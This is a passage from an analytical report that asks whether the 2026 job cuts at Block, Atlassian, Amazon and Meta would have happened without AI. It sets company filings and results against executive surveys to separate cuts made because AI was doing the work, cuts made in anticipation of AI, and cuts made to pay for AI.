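- If AI already does the work, the firm should name the system, say when it entered service and report how much of the work it completes without a person.
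- If the cut pays for AI, the firm should publish its staffing plans from before and after it approved the AI budget, and say where the savings went.
- If the cut rests on a forecast, the firm should say which tasks it expects to automate and by when, give the results of any trials, and explain who will do the work if the software is late.
- If the firm would have cut the jobs anyway, it should give the fall in sales, the cost target or the reorganization that led to the decision.

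A staffing plan written before the firm set its AI budget would be especially useful, because it is the closest thing to a record of what the firm would have done without AI. It would be imperfect evidence, since managers may already have expected to spend more on AI when they wrote it, and plans often change for other reasons. But if the plan already included most of the job cuts, the firm could not credibly say it made them to pay for AI.

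Companies would also need to report again about a year later. If a company cut staff to pay for AI, outsiders could then compare its actual AI spending with the plan and see whether the savings had gone to dividends or share buybacks instead. If it cut staff because it expected AI to do their work, outsiders would need to know how much of that work AI was doing, how much the company had stopped doing, and how much it had given to new employees or contractors. Without the last two figures, they could mistake a smaller payroll for evidence that the forecast was right.

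## Whether Block, Atlassian, Amazon and Meta would have cut anyway

The records of Block, Atlassian, Amazon and Meta suggest that all four would have cut some jobs anyway, though how many is harder to say and the number differs a lot between companies. Outsiders don't have staffing plans from before the AI spending, so they have to judge by how fast each company hired during the pandemic, whether it had cut jobs before without naming AI, how its business was doing, and what exactly it said about AI.

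### The size of Block's cut

Press reports put Block's cut at either 40% or nearly half of its staff. Both figures come from Block's *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing with the US markets regulator. In a letter to shareholders dated 26 February, included in the filing, Jack Dorsey wrote that Block was shrinking "by nearly half, from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000". Elsewhere in the filing, the company put the reduction at "more than 40%". The second figure is closer, because Block reported 10,205 full-time employees at the end of 2025 in its annual report, and a fall to 6,000 is a cut of 41%.

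Block also explained the cut differently in the two parts of the filing. Dorsey's letter attributed it to "intelligence tools". In the formal section on restructuring costs, the company wrote only that the plan would "better align our organizational structure with our operating model and strategic priorities". In the accompanying warnings to investors, it said AI might not bring the expected benefits. Block stated that the letter did not count as "filed" under one section of securities law, so the company faces less liability for the letter than for the formal section.

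Companies routinely treat results letters this way and describe restructurings blandly, so this is weak evidence that Dorsey was insincere. But Block did not name AI as the cause in the part of the filing where a false statement would have been riskier.

### What Block might have cut without AI

Block's staff grew from 3,900 in December 2019 to 12,500 in December 2022, according to a post on X described in Zee Business' *Amid AI-linked Block layoffs, Jack Dorsey on why headcount grew explosively*. The person who wrote it blamed the layoffs on Dorsey's "managerial incompetence" more than on AI. Block had reversed about a quarter of that growth by the end of 2025, and about three quarters after the February cut.

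Dorsey conceded part of the criticism in a reply on X quoted by VentureBeat: "Yes we over-hired during covid". He said this happened because he had wrongly built separate structures for Square and Cash App, which Block corrected in mid-2024. He also said his critics ignored the complexity of Block's newer lending and banking businesses. Gross profit (revenue minus the direct costs of providing a service) had stayed at about $500,000 per person from 2019 until 2024, he wrote, and Block was now aiming for more than $2 million.

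Block's gross profit grew about as fast as its staff, which tripled. This suggests that the new employees contributed, but it doesn't show that the company needed them all. A payments app can usually take on many more customers without hiring engineers in proportion, so its gross profit per employee should rise as it grows. Block's stayed flat, as one would expect if it had hired too many people.

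AI can't explain all of the later rise in Block's gross profit per employee either. Amrita Ahuja, Block's finance chief, said the figure rose to roughly $750,000 in 2024 and $1 million in 2025, and argued from this that the layoffs were not "about bloat" (Estrada, 2026, *Block's CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months*). But by March 2026 Block had been using goose, its in-house AI agent, for only about 18 months, so most of the rise to $750,000 must have had other causes, such as the job cuts Block had already made.

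Block's target of $2 million in gross profit per employee mostly reflects the February cut. With 41% fewer people and the 18% growth Block forecast for 2026, gross profit per employee would double. Any company that laid off two fifths of its staff without losing business would see a similar jump, whatever its reason.

Block was already preparing a smaller cut. It had been restructuring since 2024 while its shares lagged, and had repeatedly eliminated jobs, often after annual performance reviews, according to Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026). On 7 February, less than three weeks before Block announced the larger cut, Fortune (2026) reported that the company was warning hundreds of employees that they might lose their jobs, and that up to 10% of its workforce (about 1,000 people) was at risk.

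This report is the closest thing to a record of what Block would have done without AI, but it is imperfect because Block's leaders had come back from the holidays convinced that new AI tools meant the company could not stay the same size. By February, even the smaller cut may have been partly due to AI, or a first step towards the larger one.

Comparing Block with its competitors gives a higher estimate. Malik (2026), a technology writer and investor, calculated that Block made about $167,000 of operating income per employee in 2025, while PayPal made $269,000 and the Dutch payments company Adyen made $281,000. He blamed "a lack of operational discipline". Suppose Block had wanted only to match PayPal, and that each job cost it a hypothetical $200,000 a year. Cutting about 2,200 jobs would have been enough:

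($1.71 billion + 2,200 × $200,000) ÷ (10,205 − 2,200) ≈ $269,000

PayPal's business differs from Block's, and no company has to match a competitor's ratio within a year. Still, the two estimates give a rough range of 1,000 to 2,200 jobs that Block would have cut anyway, or a quarter to a half of its actual cuts. The number would probably be higher over two or three years, since Block had been cutting regularly.

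Financial distress doesn't explain the rest of Block's cuts. Its gross profit grew by 17% in 2025, and it told investors that it had spent $2.3 billion on share buybacks that year. It could afford AI tools, and it had no data centres on Amazon's scale to pay for. The remaining explanations are work that AI had already taken over, work that Dorsey expected it to take over, and any overstaffing beyond what the comparison with PayPal suggests.

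The timing of Block's cut doesn't show whether AI or restructuring caused it. Ahuja described the cut as part of "a two-year journey", which would have begun in early 2024. Block started developing goose then, but it also began restructuring that year.

### Block's results since the cut

Block's gross profit kept growing at about the pace it had reached before the layoffs. Block's May *Form 8-K* (2026) gives the figures for the first quarter of 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Block shares slip despite second-quarter beat and raised 2026 guidance* (2026) gives those for the second, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) gives those for the third.

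| Quarter | Gross profit | Growth on a year earlier | Growth in adjusted operating income |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fourth of 2025 (before the cut) | $2.87bn | 24% | 46% |
| First of 2026 | $2.91bn | 27% | 56% |
| Second of 2026 | $3.17bn | 25% | 57% |
| Third of 2026 | $3.23bn | 22% | 92% |

Adjusted operating income leaves out costs such as severance. Block made an operating loss of $172 million in the first quarter, when most of its restructuring charges fell due. Those charges eventually totaled $495 million, according to Quartr's *Block (XYZ) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026).

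Block raised its forecast of 2026 gross profit three times, from $12.2 billion in February to $12.63 billion in November, when it also forecast 15% growth for 2027. Its shares rose from $54.53 just before it announced the layoffs (Kurtenbach, 2026) to $87.63 at the close on 4 November, the day after its third-quarter results (SmartArena, *Block*, 2026). After eight months, any harm from the layoffs had not appeared in the company's main financial figures.

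Much of the growth came from lending, which needs few extra staff. Block's consumer loans grew by 40% in the third quarter, to $19 billion, and 24/7 Wall St. attributes the rise in adjusted operating income almost entirely to Cash App's lending. But more lending also brings more bad debt, and Block's losses on loans and transactions rose by 65.6% to $601.7 million, according to *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* (Shaju and Srivastava, 2026). Block counts these losses as operating expenses, so they don't reduce its gross profit. Subtracting them lowers the third quarter's growth from 22% to about 15%.

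The same results give a rough idea of how much the cut saved. Gross profit rose by about $580 million from a year earlier, but losses on loans and transactions also rose by about $240 million, leaving a gain of $340 million. Adjusted operating income rose by $443 million, so Block's other costs must have fallen by about $100 million. At $200,000 a year per job, 4,000 fewer employees would save $200 million a quarter, twice that amount. Block has presumably spent the difference elsewhere, possibly on marketing, AI or higher pay for those who stayed.

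Block's spending on product development fell by only 11%, to $636 million, according to 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. The report cites this fall, alongside rising gross profit, as a sign that AI is filling the gaps left by departed staff, but overstaffing would explain the same results equally well.

The output of Block's engineers is better evidence for Dorsey. Block told shareholders in May that each engineer was making more than 2.5 times as many changes to its live software as in January. Cutting 41% of the engineers would have raised the average by only about 70%, even if those who left had produced no code. The remaining engineers must therefore have been making more changes than before. If Block cut engineers in proportion to its other staff, the total number of changes rose by nearly half.

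Block said that changing its software faster hadn't made it less reliable. Changes caused problems over 40% less often in the first quarter than in the previous one, although two thirds of the first quarter had passed before the layoffs.

Block chose these metrics itself. The number of changes is also a poor guide to their value, since AI makes it easy to produce many small ones. But overstaffing alone can't explain an increase of this size. The evidence covers engineering and has little bearing on Block's layoffs in other departments.

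Block's results refute the claim that the company couldn't function without the 4,000 people it dismissed, but they can't show whether those employees were surplus or AI had learned to do their work. The company would have kept growing in either case. Financial results also lag behind staffing decisions, because customers mostly use products that a company built in earlier years. If Block cut too deeply, the first signs would be fewer new products and slower repairs, and gross profit would suffer later.

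Dorsey has since gained another reason to credit AI. Block launched Builderlab, a platform that sells its internal AI tools to other companies, and its chief operating officer, Owen Jennings, expected Block to earn its first revenue directly from AI tools in the fourth quarter. Dorsey had told investors in August that other businesses could copy Block's reorganization (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*). Customers are more likely to buy the tools if they believe AI allowed Block to cut two fifths of its staff.

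Qué!'s *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026), published on 5 December, reports that Dorsey also attributed the 4,000 layoffs to a chain of command that slowed the flow of information. Companies were removing layers of managers for that reason long before AI. His explanation involves AI only if software now does some of the coordinating those managers did.

### Atlassian and the fear of AI

Atlassian hired almost as heavily as Block. Its staff grew from about 3,600 in mid-2019 to about 8,800 in mid-2022, and in March 2023 it cut about 500 jobs, or 5%, without blaming AI. When it cut 1,600 more in March 2026, Bloomberg's *Atlassian to Reduce 1,600 Jobs in the Latest AI-Linked Cuts* (2026) attributed the decision to AI and to an industry-wide slowdown since the pandemic.

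Atlassian's cloud revenue had grown by 26% to about $1.07 billion, according to longform.social's *Atlassian cuts 1,600 jobs to fund AI and enterprise expansion* (2026), so weak demand doesn't explain the job cuts. But its shares had lost more than half their value since January, as investors sold stock in software companies whose products they thought AI agents might replace, a sell-off described in The Next Web's *Atlassian is cutting 1,600 jobs and replacing its CTO*. The company was also still trying to become consistently profitable.

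The fall in Atlassian's shares is a way for AI to cause layoffs regardless of what the company's own AI could do. Without AI to worry investors, the shares would probably not have halved, and Atlassian's managers would have been under less pressure to show that they could control costs. Under the counterfactual definition, any job cuts caused by that pressure are not AI washing, even if no software did the work and none of the savings went to AI. Atlassian didn't give this reason, though few chief executives would want to tell staff that they were losing their jobs because investors expected AI to ruin the business.

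Mike Cannon-Brookes, Atlassian's chief executive, told employees that the layoffs were "primarily about adaptation" to the different skills the company now needed, according to UC Today. He said the savings would go toward investing in AI, funding sales and strengthening the company's finances. Atlassian could have wanted the last two even without AI.

Tech Newsday's *Atlassian cuts 10% of workforce as company restructures around AI* (2026) reports that more than 900 of the 1,600 jobs cut were in software research and development, where AI's effect on productivity is easiest to believe. But Cannon-Brookes had earlier predicted that Atlassian would employ more engineers in five years. He reasoned that there is no fixed amount of technology to create, so more efficient engineers would create more of it. He may still be right, but in the meantime Atlassian behaved like a company that wanted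 cheaper software development, or one that wanted to move money from engineers to salespeople.

Atlassian would probably have cut some jobs even without AI, given its earlier hiring, its lack of steady profits and its 2023 layoffs. But the company was growing, and the cut came just after its shares collapsed, which suggests that without AI the cut would have been smaller or come later.

### What Jassy said about Amazon

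Critics and defenders of the AI explanation both quote Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, because he has made statements that suit each side. In June 2025 he told employees that he expected AI to shrink Amazon's corporate workforce over the next few years. On 28 October the company announced 14,000 corporate job cuts. Two days later, on an earnings call, he said the cuts were "not really financially driven" and "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least", and attributed them to culture. *CEO Andy Jassy says Amazon’s 14,000 layoffs weren’t about cutting costs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) and Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI* (2025) both report the remark. He also blamed the speed of Amazon's past growth and said he wanted the company to operate like "the world's largest startup", according to Entrepreneur's *Amazon CEO Reveals the Real Reason Behind the Company’s 14,000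 Job Cuts*.

Jassy was speaking about the first 14,000 job cuts. Amazon announced the other 16,000 three months later, and by saying "not right now" he had not ruled out AI playing a larger part by then. The remark is also consistent with his June forecast, which was about the next few years.

People can quote Jassy as evidence that AI did not cause the cuts, but he also denied a financial motive, so his account doesn't support the critics' usual explanation. They would still call it an ordinary cut.

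Amazon may have wanted lower costs even though it had plenty of money. Its revenue that quarter rose 13% to $180.2 billion and its profit was about $21 billion, according to Techzine's *Amazon CEO says mass layoffs weren’t to cut costs*, while it set aside $1.8 billion for severance. Its finance chief later promised to find savings to offset its capital spending.

Amazon's workforce nearly doubled from 798,000 in 2019 to 1.5 million in June 2025, but most of those people work in warehouses and only about 350,000 have corporate jobs. The increase therefore doesn't show whether Amazon over-hired corporate staff, the group it cut. The October round removed about 4% of corporate staff, and the two rounds together removed about 9%.

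Amazon had already cut about 27,000 jobs in 2022 and 2023, mostly corporate ones, without blaming AI. In September 2024 Jassy tried to remove layers of management by telling each division to raise its ratio of ordinary staff to managers by at least 15% within about six months. That was more than a year before the October cuts and well before his forecast about AI, so Amazon would probably have cut some managers anyway.

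### ASML as a comparison

ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, announced 1,700 job cuts in January 2026, roughly 4% of its staff, without blaming AI. Its cuts are a useful check on Jassy's account because ASML, like Amazon, was doing well and said it wanted fewer layers of management.

ASML, a profitable technology company, decided to cut 4% of its staff to remove layers, and it didn't cite AI. Amazon's October layoffs were also 4% of its corporate workforce. If ASML's managers made that decision for ordinary reasons, it's easy to believe that Amazon's did too.

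ASML is only one company, and AI has affected it too, by raising demand for its machines. Unlike Amazon, it wasn't planning to spend $200 billion in a year, so it is a poor guide to whether AI spending contributed to Amazon's later cuts. It is even less useful for judging Block's cuts, because a company that would cut 4% of its staff to simplify its management would not necessarily cut 41%.

### Meta's two reasons

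Meta had the longest history of large cuts for reasons other than AI. It grew from about 45,000 employees at the end of 2019 to about 86,000 at the end of 2022, then cut about 21,000 jobs in two rounds that Mark Zuckerberg blamed on over-hiring and a need for efficiency. In early 2025 it dismissed about 5% of its staff as low performers. Zuckerberg said he wanted "the best people on our teams" for an intense year, according to Fortune (2026).

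Over-hiring during the pandemic can't fully explain Meta's 2026 cut, because the company had already reversed much of that hiring. Its workforce had fallen to about 67,000 by the end of 2023. It then grew to almost 79,000 by the end of 2025, according to Quartz (2026). The 2026 cut undid about two thirds of this growth, which Meta had chosen after its "year of efficiency", when AI was already a consideration.

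Meta had already cut hundreds of jobs earlier in the year, according to The Verge's *Meta is laying off 10 percent of its staff* (2026). In April it announced 8,000 layoffs, effective 20 May, which was about half the largest number Reuters had suggested. But Meta also dropped plans to fill 6,000 vacancies, OPB's *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (2026) reported. The layoffs and vacancies together equal almost 18% of its workforce at the end of 2025, so Meta reduced its planned size by nearly as much as layoffs on the scale Reuters suggested would have.

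Quartz reported at the start of May that Meta was expected to make more cuts in the second half of the year. Zuckerberg later told staff that he did not expect any more company-wide layoffs in 2026, according to VCPost (2026).

In her memo, Janelle Gale described Meta's cuts as part of a "continued effort to run the company more efficiently". Meta used similar language in 2023, when it was already pursuing efficiency and had not yet begun spending so heavily on AI. Supporters of the funding explanation quote a later part of the same sentence, about offsetting Meta's "other investments".

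The departments that lost staff suggest a mixture of causes too. They included Reality Labs, which develops Meta's virtual-reality products, as well as recruiting, sales, global operations and the Facebook division. Meta was already retreating from virtual reality, so Reality Labs would probably have shrunk without AI, though perhaps more slowly if Zuckerberg had not seen AI as a better investment. Closing 6,000 vacancies also reduced Meta's need for recruiters, whatever its reason for closing them.

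Analysts at the investment bank Evercore estimated that Meta's layoffs would save about $3 billion a year, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta First Asked Employees to Work From Home*. Meta was then planning capital spending of $125 billion to $145 billion in 2026, up from $72.2 billion in 2025. The savings would cover about 2% of that spending, or 4% to 6% of the increase, so layoffs could not pay for the data centres, as was also the case at Amazon.

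Even so, the need to fund AI explains Meta's cuts better than Amazon's. Meta gave it as a reason at the time, and its profits were not under strain. HCAMag's *Meta to cut 10% of its workforce* concludes from Meta's accounts that the pressure came from its capital spending plan. Zuckerberg had also let the workforce grow for two years before cutting it, and the cost of AI was the largest change in Meta's finances over that time. Without that cost, Meta would probably have shrunk Reality Labs and dismissed some low performers, as it had the year before, but would have had much less reason to cut 8,000 people at once.

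### The four companies compared

The last column of the table gives the most likely outcome over about a year if AI had not existed. Only the estimate for Block is based on a calculation, which is rough.

| Company | Staff during the hiring boom | Earlier cuts not blamed on AI | Business at the time of the cut | AI's role, according to the company | Likely outcome without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
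| Block | 3,900 in 2019; 12,500 in 2022 | Repeated rounds from 2024 | Gross profit up 24%; shares lagging | AI tools let a much smaller team do more | About 1,000 to 2,200 cuts instead of over 4,000 |
| Atlassian | About 3,600 in 2019; 8,800 in 2022 | About 500 jobs in 2023 | Cloud revenue up 26%; shares down by more than half since January | Savings help pay for AI, which also changes the skills needed | A smaller or later cut than 1,600 |
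| Amazon | Total nearly doubled, mostly in warehouses | About 27,000 jobs in 2022 and 2023 | Revenue up 13%; quarterly profit of $21bn | "Not even really AI-driven" in October; layers and bureaucracy in January | Most of the first 14,000 cuts; the next 16,000 are uncertain |
| Meta | About 45,000 in 2019; 86,000 in 2022 | About 21,000 jobs in 2022 and 2023; 5% of staff in 2025 | Quarterly profit of nearly $27bn; capital spending close to doubling | Savings offset "other investments" | Cuts at Reality Labs and of low performers, well short of 8,000 |

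## Whether AI was already doing the work when firms cut

Company records show how fast a firm hired and what it spent, but rarely whether software had taken over the work of the people who left. Surveys of executives provide more direct evidence. In surveys from late 2025, just before most of the layoffs that started the debate, very few executives reported large job cuts due to AI their firms already used. Many more said they had cut jobs because of what they expected AI to do.

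### Cuts made ahead of the technology

Thomas Davenport, a professor at Babson College, and Laks Srinivasan, who runs the Return on AI Institute, asked executives about both kinds of cut. They published the results in Harvard Business Review in January 2026. Their sample was 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries and 32 industries, according to HRTechCube's *Study*, a copy of the institute's press release. This is the survey in which 60% of executives had reduced headcount in anticipation of AI. Work Forward's *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy* quotes the full breakdown:

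| What the firm had done | Executives | What the answer measures |
|---|---:|---|
| Made low to moderate reductions in anticipation of AI | 39% | Anticipatory cuts |
| Made large reductions in anticipation of AI | 21% | Anticipatory cuts |
| Hired fewer people in anticipation of future AI | 29% | Slower hiring, not layoffs |
| Made large reductions because of AI in actual use | 2% | Replacement cuts |

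Comparing the 60% with the 2% exaggerates the gap, because the 2% leaves out small and moderate cuts. Large cuts in anticipation of AI (21%) were still about ten times as common as large cuts due to AI already in use. The four answers add up to 91%, so executives may have had to choose one. In that case, a firm that cut jobs for both reasons would appear only once.

According to the press release, nearly 90% of organizations had "reduced or frozen hiring" in anticipation of AI. That figure appears to be the sum of the first three rows, so it combines firms that laid off many people with firms that only hired fewer.

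The executives also counted more than chatbots and coding agents as AI. Half named analytical AI, such as forecasting software, as their most valuable kind, 40% named rule-based automation, and only 9% named generative AI, which writes text and code. The 2% may therefore include some cuts due to much older technology.

Davenport and Srinivasan advised firms, "Don't make workforce decisions based on AI potential that hasn't been proven yet", according to Human Resources Director's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential*. Their institute is the research partner of Scaled Agile, which sells management training, and the report's main conclusion is that firms that train their people get more from AI. The partnership is a reason for some caution about that conclusion, but it gives the institute no obvious motive to understate cuts in which AI replaced workers.

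### Nine in ten firms saw no effect

A much larger survey found far fewer job cuts of any kind due to AI. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026 how AI had changed employment at their firms over the previous three years. More than 90% reported no effect on employment, and 89% reported no effect on productivity, defined as sales per employee.

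Executives estimated that AI's average effect on employment was close to zero. It had lowered employment by 0.09% in the United States and 0.14% in Britain, they estimated, and raised it by 0.07% in Germany and 0.32% in Australia. The estimates cover every way AI could change headcount, including replacement of workers, cuts made to fund AI or in anticipation of it, hiring freezes and new jobs.

These answers are hard to reconcile with the ones Davenport and Srinivasan collected. An executive who cut jobs in anticipation of AI should have said that AI reduced employment, since the firm would otherwise have kept those people. But only about one in ten executives in the four countries reported any effect on employment, and some of those reported an increase.

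Much of the difference probably comes from who answered. About 31% of the firms in the four-country survey did not use AI, while 90% of Davenport and Srinivasan's executives said their organizations were getting value from it. The recruitment methods may matter too. Central banks helped run three of the four national surveys, and Yotzov and colleagues stress that the American and British panels recruit executives by telephone and don't pay them. They warn that as many as 80% of respondents to paid online surveys of executives can be impostors. The institute didn't explain in its press release how it found its executives. The four-country survey is therefore the better guide to how common AI-related cuts were across the economy. Davenport and Srinivasan's survey is more useful for learning whether firms that already used AI cut jobs because of what it was doing or what they expected it to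 do.

The averages in the four-country survey could hide a few very deep cuts, which matters for companies like Block. Executives chose from five answers, and the researchers counted any fall of more than 5% as 7.5%, so a firm that cut 41% of its staff because of AI would count as having cut 7.5%. This doesn't affect the finding that nine in ten firms saw no change.

The same executives expected AI to do more over the next three years. On average, they predicted that it would raise productivity by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7%, which would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs in the four countries by 2028. American executives expected it to raise productivity by 2.3% and reduce employment by 1.2%. But 63% of all executives expected no effect on employment.

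They also expected most of the reduction to happen without layoffs. Some of the British executives who expected a reduction answered a follow-up question about how it would happen, and they attributed around two thirds of it to hiring fewer people.

### What finance chiefs reported

Another survey from the same months separated large firms from small ones. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 American finance executives. Most belonged to a regular panel that answered between 11 November and 16 December 2025, according to the Richmond Fed's *How Might AI Change the Workplace* (2026).

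These executives reported that AI had hardly changed employment in 2025, at either large or small firms. For 2026, those at firms with 500 or more employees expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7%, while those at smaller firms expected a rise of 0.08%. Weighted to represent the whole economy, their answers imply about 502,000 fewer jobs (95% confidence interval of about 262,000 to 741,000), or less than 0.4% of the workforce. Finance and high-skill services account for roughly three quarters of the expected loss.

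When researchers asked executives which roles and responsibilities AI would replace, 44% named some. Fortune (2026) reported this as 44% of firms planning AI-related job cuts, but a firm can hand a task such as data entry to software and give the clerk other work.

Fortune also described the expected loss as nine times the 55,000 cuts that employers blamed on AI in 2025. The 55,000 figure is Challenger's count of announced cuts, while the finance chiefs estimated the net change in employment, so the ratio doesn't show that AI layoffs were about to grow ninefold.

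The finance chiefs' answers about productivity are a good reason to treat executives' impressions with care. Baslandze and colleagues measured productivity in two ways. They asked directly how much AI had raised output per worker, and they also calculated a figure from the executives' other answers:

implied productivity growth = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI

For instance, if AI raised a firm's revenue by 1% and reduced its staff by 0.5%, the implied productivity gain would be 1.5%. The executives reported an average productivity gain of 1.8% for 2025, but the implied gain was 0.6% (Fortune, 2026).

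The researchers think the main reason is delay, because staff spend time learning and experimenting before the benefits reach revenue. The implied gain for 2026 was about 1.8%, which fits this explanation because it matches the gain executives reported for 2025. But the 2026 figure is a forecast by the same executives, and John Graham, one of the researchers, told Fortune that finance chiefs might just be "optimistic about all the potential". In any case, a gain of 1.8% would let a firm cut less than 2% of its staff without reducing output, so neither measure could justify a deep cut at a typical firm.

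### Whether cuts went with better returns

Job cuts were much more common among large companies that were trying out AI, but the cuts were not associated with better results. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, surveyed 350 executives in the third quarter of 2025 and published the results in May. All worked at companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue that were testing or using AI agents, intelligent automation or other autonomous technology. About 80% reported workforce reductions.

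Gartner's 80% figure covers workforce reductions in general, and it may be close to what one would expect of large companies anyway. S&P Global found that 83% of the companies in its index of 1,200 large firms had fewer employees in January 2026 than a year earlier, and cautioned that AI could not be the only cause. The two figures use different periods and definitions, but the comparison makes it risky to call all of the reductions in Gartner's survey AI layoffs.

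Companies that reported high returns from AI were about as likely to have cut staff as those with modest or negative results. Helen Poitevin, a Gartner analyst, concluded that layoffs "may create budget room, but they do not create return". If AI had been taking over jobs successfully, the firms with the best returns would probably have cut staff more often.

Gartner's published comparison counts how many firms cut staff, not how deeply they cut. A company that dismissed 1% of its staff counts the same as one that dismissed 30%. Cuts were so common in both groups that the comparison could easily have missed a difference in depth. *AI isn’t paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026) quotes Poitevin as saying the cuts looked like "a kind of one-time exercise by many in small amounts". That description better fits firms testing what they could do without than firms whose software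 had taken over whole departments.

Baslandze and colleagues asked finance chiefs why their firms were investing in AI and compared the reasons with the implied gains. Firms that rated new or better products as an important reason had larger gains in both 2025 and 2026, as did those that wanted to reach or serve customers better. Firms that wanted to reduce labour costs had no clear advantage. This is a correlation among a few hundred firms over a short period, and savings from layoffs can take longer than a year to appear.

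### How layoffs affect employees' view of AI

Mark Ma, the business professor at Pittsburgh, offers a reason why layoffs might not benefit companies. His team found that employees wrote much more negatively about AI after AI layoffs, which suggests that companies can lose the cooperation of the people who stay. Companies need those people to learn the tools, find uses for them and tell managers which tasks could be automated. Employees who expect to lose their jobs as a result have good reason not to help.

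The Glassdoor reviews that Ma's team collected support this account. Ma writes that comments about AI were much more negative than the reviews as a whole, and that those about job security were the most critical. Employees also complained of too little training, few chances to improve their skills, poor leadership on AI and tools that didn't make them more productive. The complaint about training seems fair, since 58% of organizations in Davenport and Srinivasan's survey had not trained employees in basic use of AI.

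Some of the drop in sentiment after layoffs could reflect a change in who was posting reviews, because people who have just lost their jobs have a new reason to write one. Layoffs of any kind also upset staff, so part of the drop might have happened regardless of the reason companies gave.

Ma goes further and presents AI layoffs as an important reason companies haven't seen the productivity gains they expected, but they can't be the main reason at most firms. He cites an Atlanta Fed study in which about 90% of executives saw no productivity gain. This is apparently the four-country survey, which Yotzov and colleagues also released through that bank. More than 90% of executives in that survey said AI had not changed employment either, so most of the firms without gains had made no AI layoffs that could have upset their staff. Layoffs elsewhere may still worry employees, but a simpler explanation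 is that most firms were using AI too little for it to affect sales per employee.

Ma's explanation is more plausible for the minority of firms that cut jobs and blamed AI. His team also found that some companies made cuts to fund AI before they invested in it. Such cuts are riskier if they make the remaining staff less willing to use the AI.

### How the answers changed during 2026

Executives' forecasts of AI job cuts mostly rose during 2026, but the cuts they reported remained much less common. In the first quarter, finance chiefs still gave much the same answers as in late 2025, according to the Fuqua School of Business' *CFO Outlook Holds Up Despite Continued Tariff Concerns, Uncertainty*.

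Survey results from the first half of the year also depended heavily on the question asked. In March, only 9% of chief executives of large US companies told the consultancy KPMG they planned to cut their workforce that year because of AI, while 55% expected AI to increase hiring, according to Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026). A survey by Mercer, another consultancy, led to nearly the opposite headline in Gizmodo, *99% of CEOs Expect AI-Driven Layoffs in the Next Two Years*. Mercer questioned 825 senior executives and 1,650 heads of personnel in 16 countries, according to Nordqvist's *CEOs planning job cuts* (2026).

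Both results could be accurate. Mercer asked about layoffs over the next two years, and KPMG asked about the size of the workforce over the next year. A company that replaces 50 clerks with AI and hires 100 engineers has made AI layoffs but has also grown. Neither survey shows that AI was already doing anyone's work, since both asked about the future.

The best check on such forecasts comes from the consultancy McKinsey, which asked the same questions a year apart. For *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people between 4 May and 8 June 2026, including many executives as well as middle managers and other staff. The table covers respondents whose organizations regularly used AI.

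| AI's effect on total employment | Expected in mid-2025 for the next year | Reported in mid-2026 for the past year | Expected in mid-2026 for the next year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Decrease | 32% | 14% | 39% |
| Little or no change | 43% | 66% | 43% |
| Increase | 13% | 8% | 10% |
| Don't know | 12% | 13% | 8% |

The number of people who reported a decrease was less than half the number who had expected one. The same pattern held among the 552 who answered both surveys, so a change in who responded can't explain it. Vanessa Parli of Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI told CIO Dive that earlier forecasts of headcount reductions had also turned out too high.

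The McKinsey figures suggest that the forecasts behind anticipatory cuts often overstate what happens within a year, although the figures measure changes in staffing, not whether the technology worked. They also do not show how many of the reported decreases were replacement cuts, because a respondent whose firm had stopped hiring, or had cut jobs to pay for AI, could say that AI had contributed to a smaller workforce.

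Another survey that asked about results, from S&P Global, suggests that AI's effect on jobs had turned negative by 2026, after S&P described it as neutral or slightly positive in 2025. In the later survey, the share of businesses that had reduced their workforce because of AI was five percentage points higher than the share that had increased it. Among large enterprises, the gap was eight points. These figures count businesses, so they don't show how many jobs AI had eliminated. Businesses expected a smaller gap of two points in the coming year, in contrast to the gloomier forecasts in McKinsey's survey.

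AI-related headcount reductions were still rare among British businesses of all sizes in June 2026. Of the businesses using AI, 4% told the Office for National Statistics (ONS) that it had reduced their headcount, The Next Web reports. Small firms make up most businesses, and few firms of any size relied heavily on AI. Of those with at least ten employees, 15% said more than half of their staff used AI in their daily work, according to the ONS.

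In October the accountancy firm Deloitte reported that 52% of finance chiefs at large British businesses expected AI to reduce headcount, according to The Straits Times' *AI to cut headcount at more than half of British firms* (2026). Most thought adoption was still at an early stage, with only a quarter of the planned change achieved, so if firms made the cuts straight away, many would be anticipatory.

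*Workforce cuts risk undermining AI investments* (Woollacott, 2026) cites a Gartner survey reported on 1 December. In it, 54% of businesses with at least $250 million in annual revenue planned to fund AI through cost-cutting and fewer selling, general and administrative staff (roughly, office staff outside production). Only 4% were funding it from savings that their existing AI had produced. If AI had already been doing the work of many former employees, far more firms would probably be using those savings to pay for new AI.

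The 54% figure is the most direct survey evidence that cuts made to pay for AI extend beyond companies that build data centres. But it measures plans and combines job cuts with other savings. Only a quarter of firms had actually funded AI by spending less on staff or consultants, while 46% had added new money to their budgets.

### What the surveys can show about technology firms

Few firms in these surveys resemble Amazon or Block. In the finance chiefs' survey, the median large firm expected to spend $300,000 on AI in 2026, mostly on subscriptions and other running costs. A firm doesn't need to lay off thousands of people to afford that, so its answers are little help in judging whether Meta or Oracle cut jobs to pay for AI.

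The closest comparison in the four-country survey is with British information and communications firms. They reported the largest productivity gains of any British industry, but their average gain was only 0.8% over three years. The survey's scale would have counted even a doubling of productivity as 7.5%, so one company could have made exceptional gains without showing up in the average, but large gains cannot have been common in the industry.

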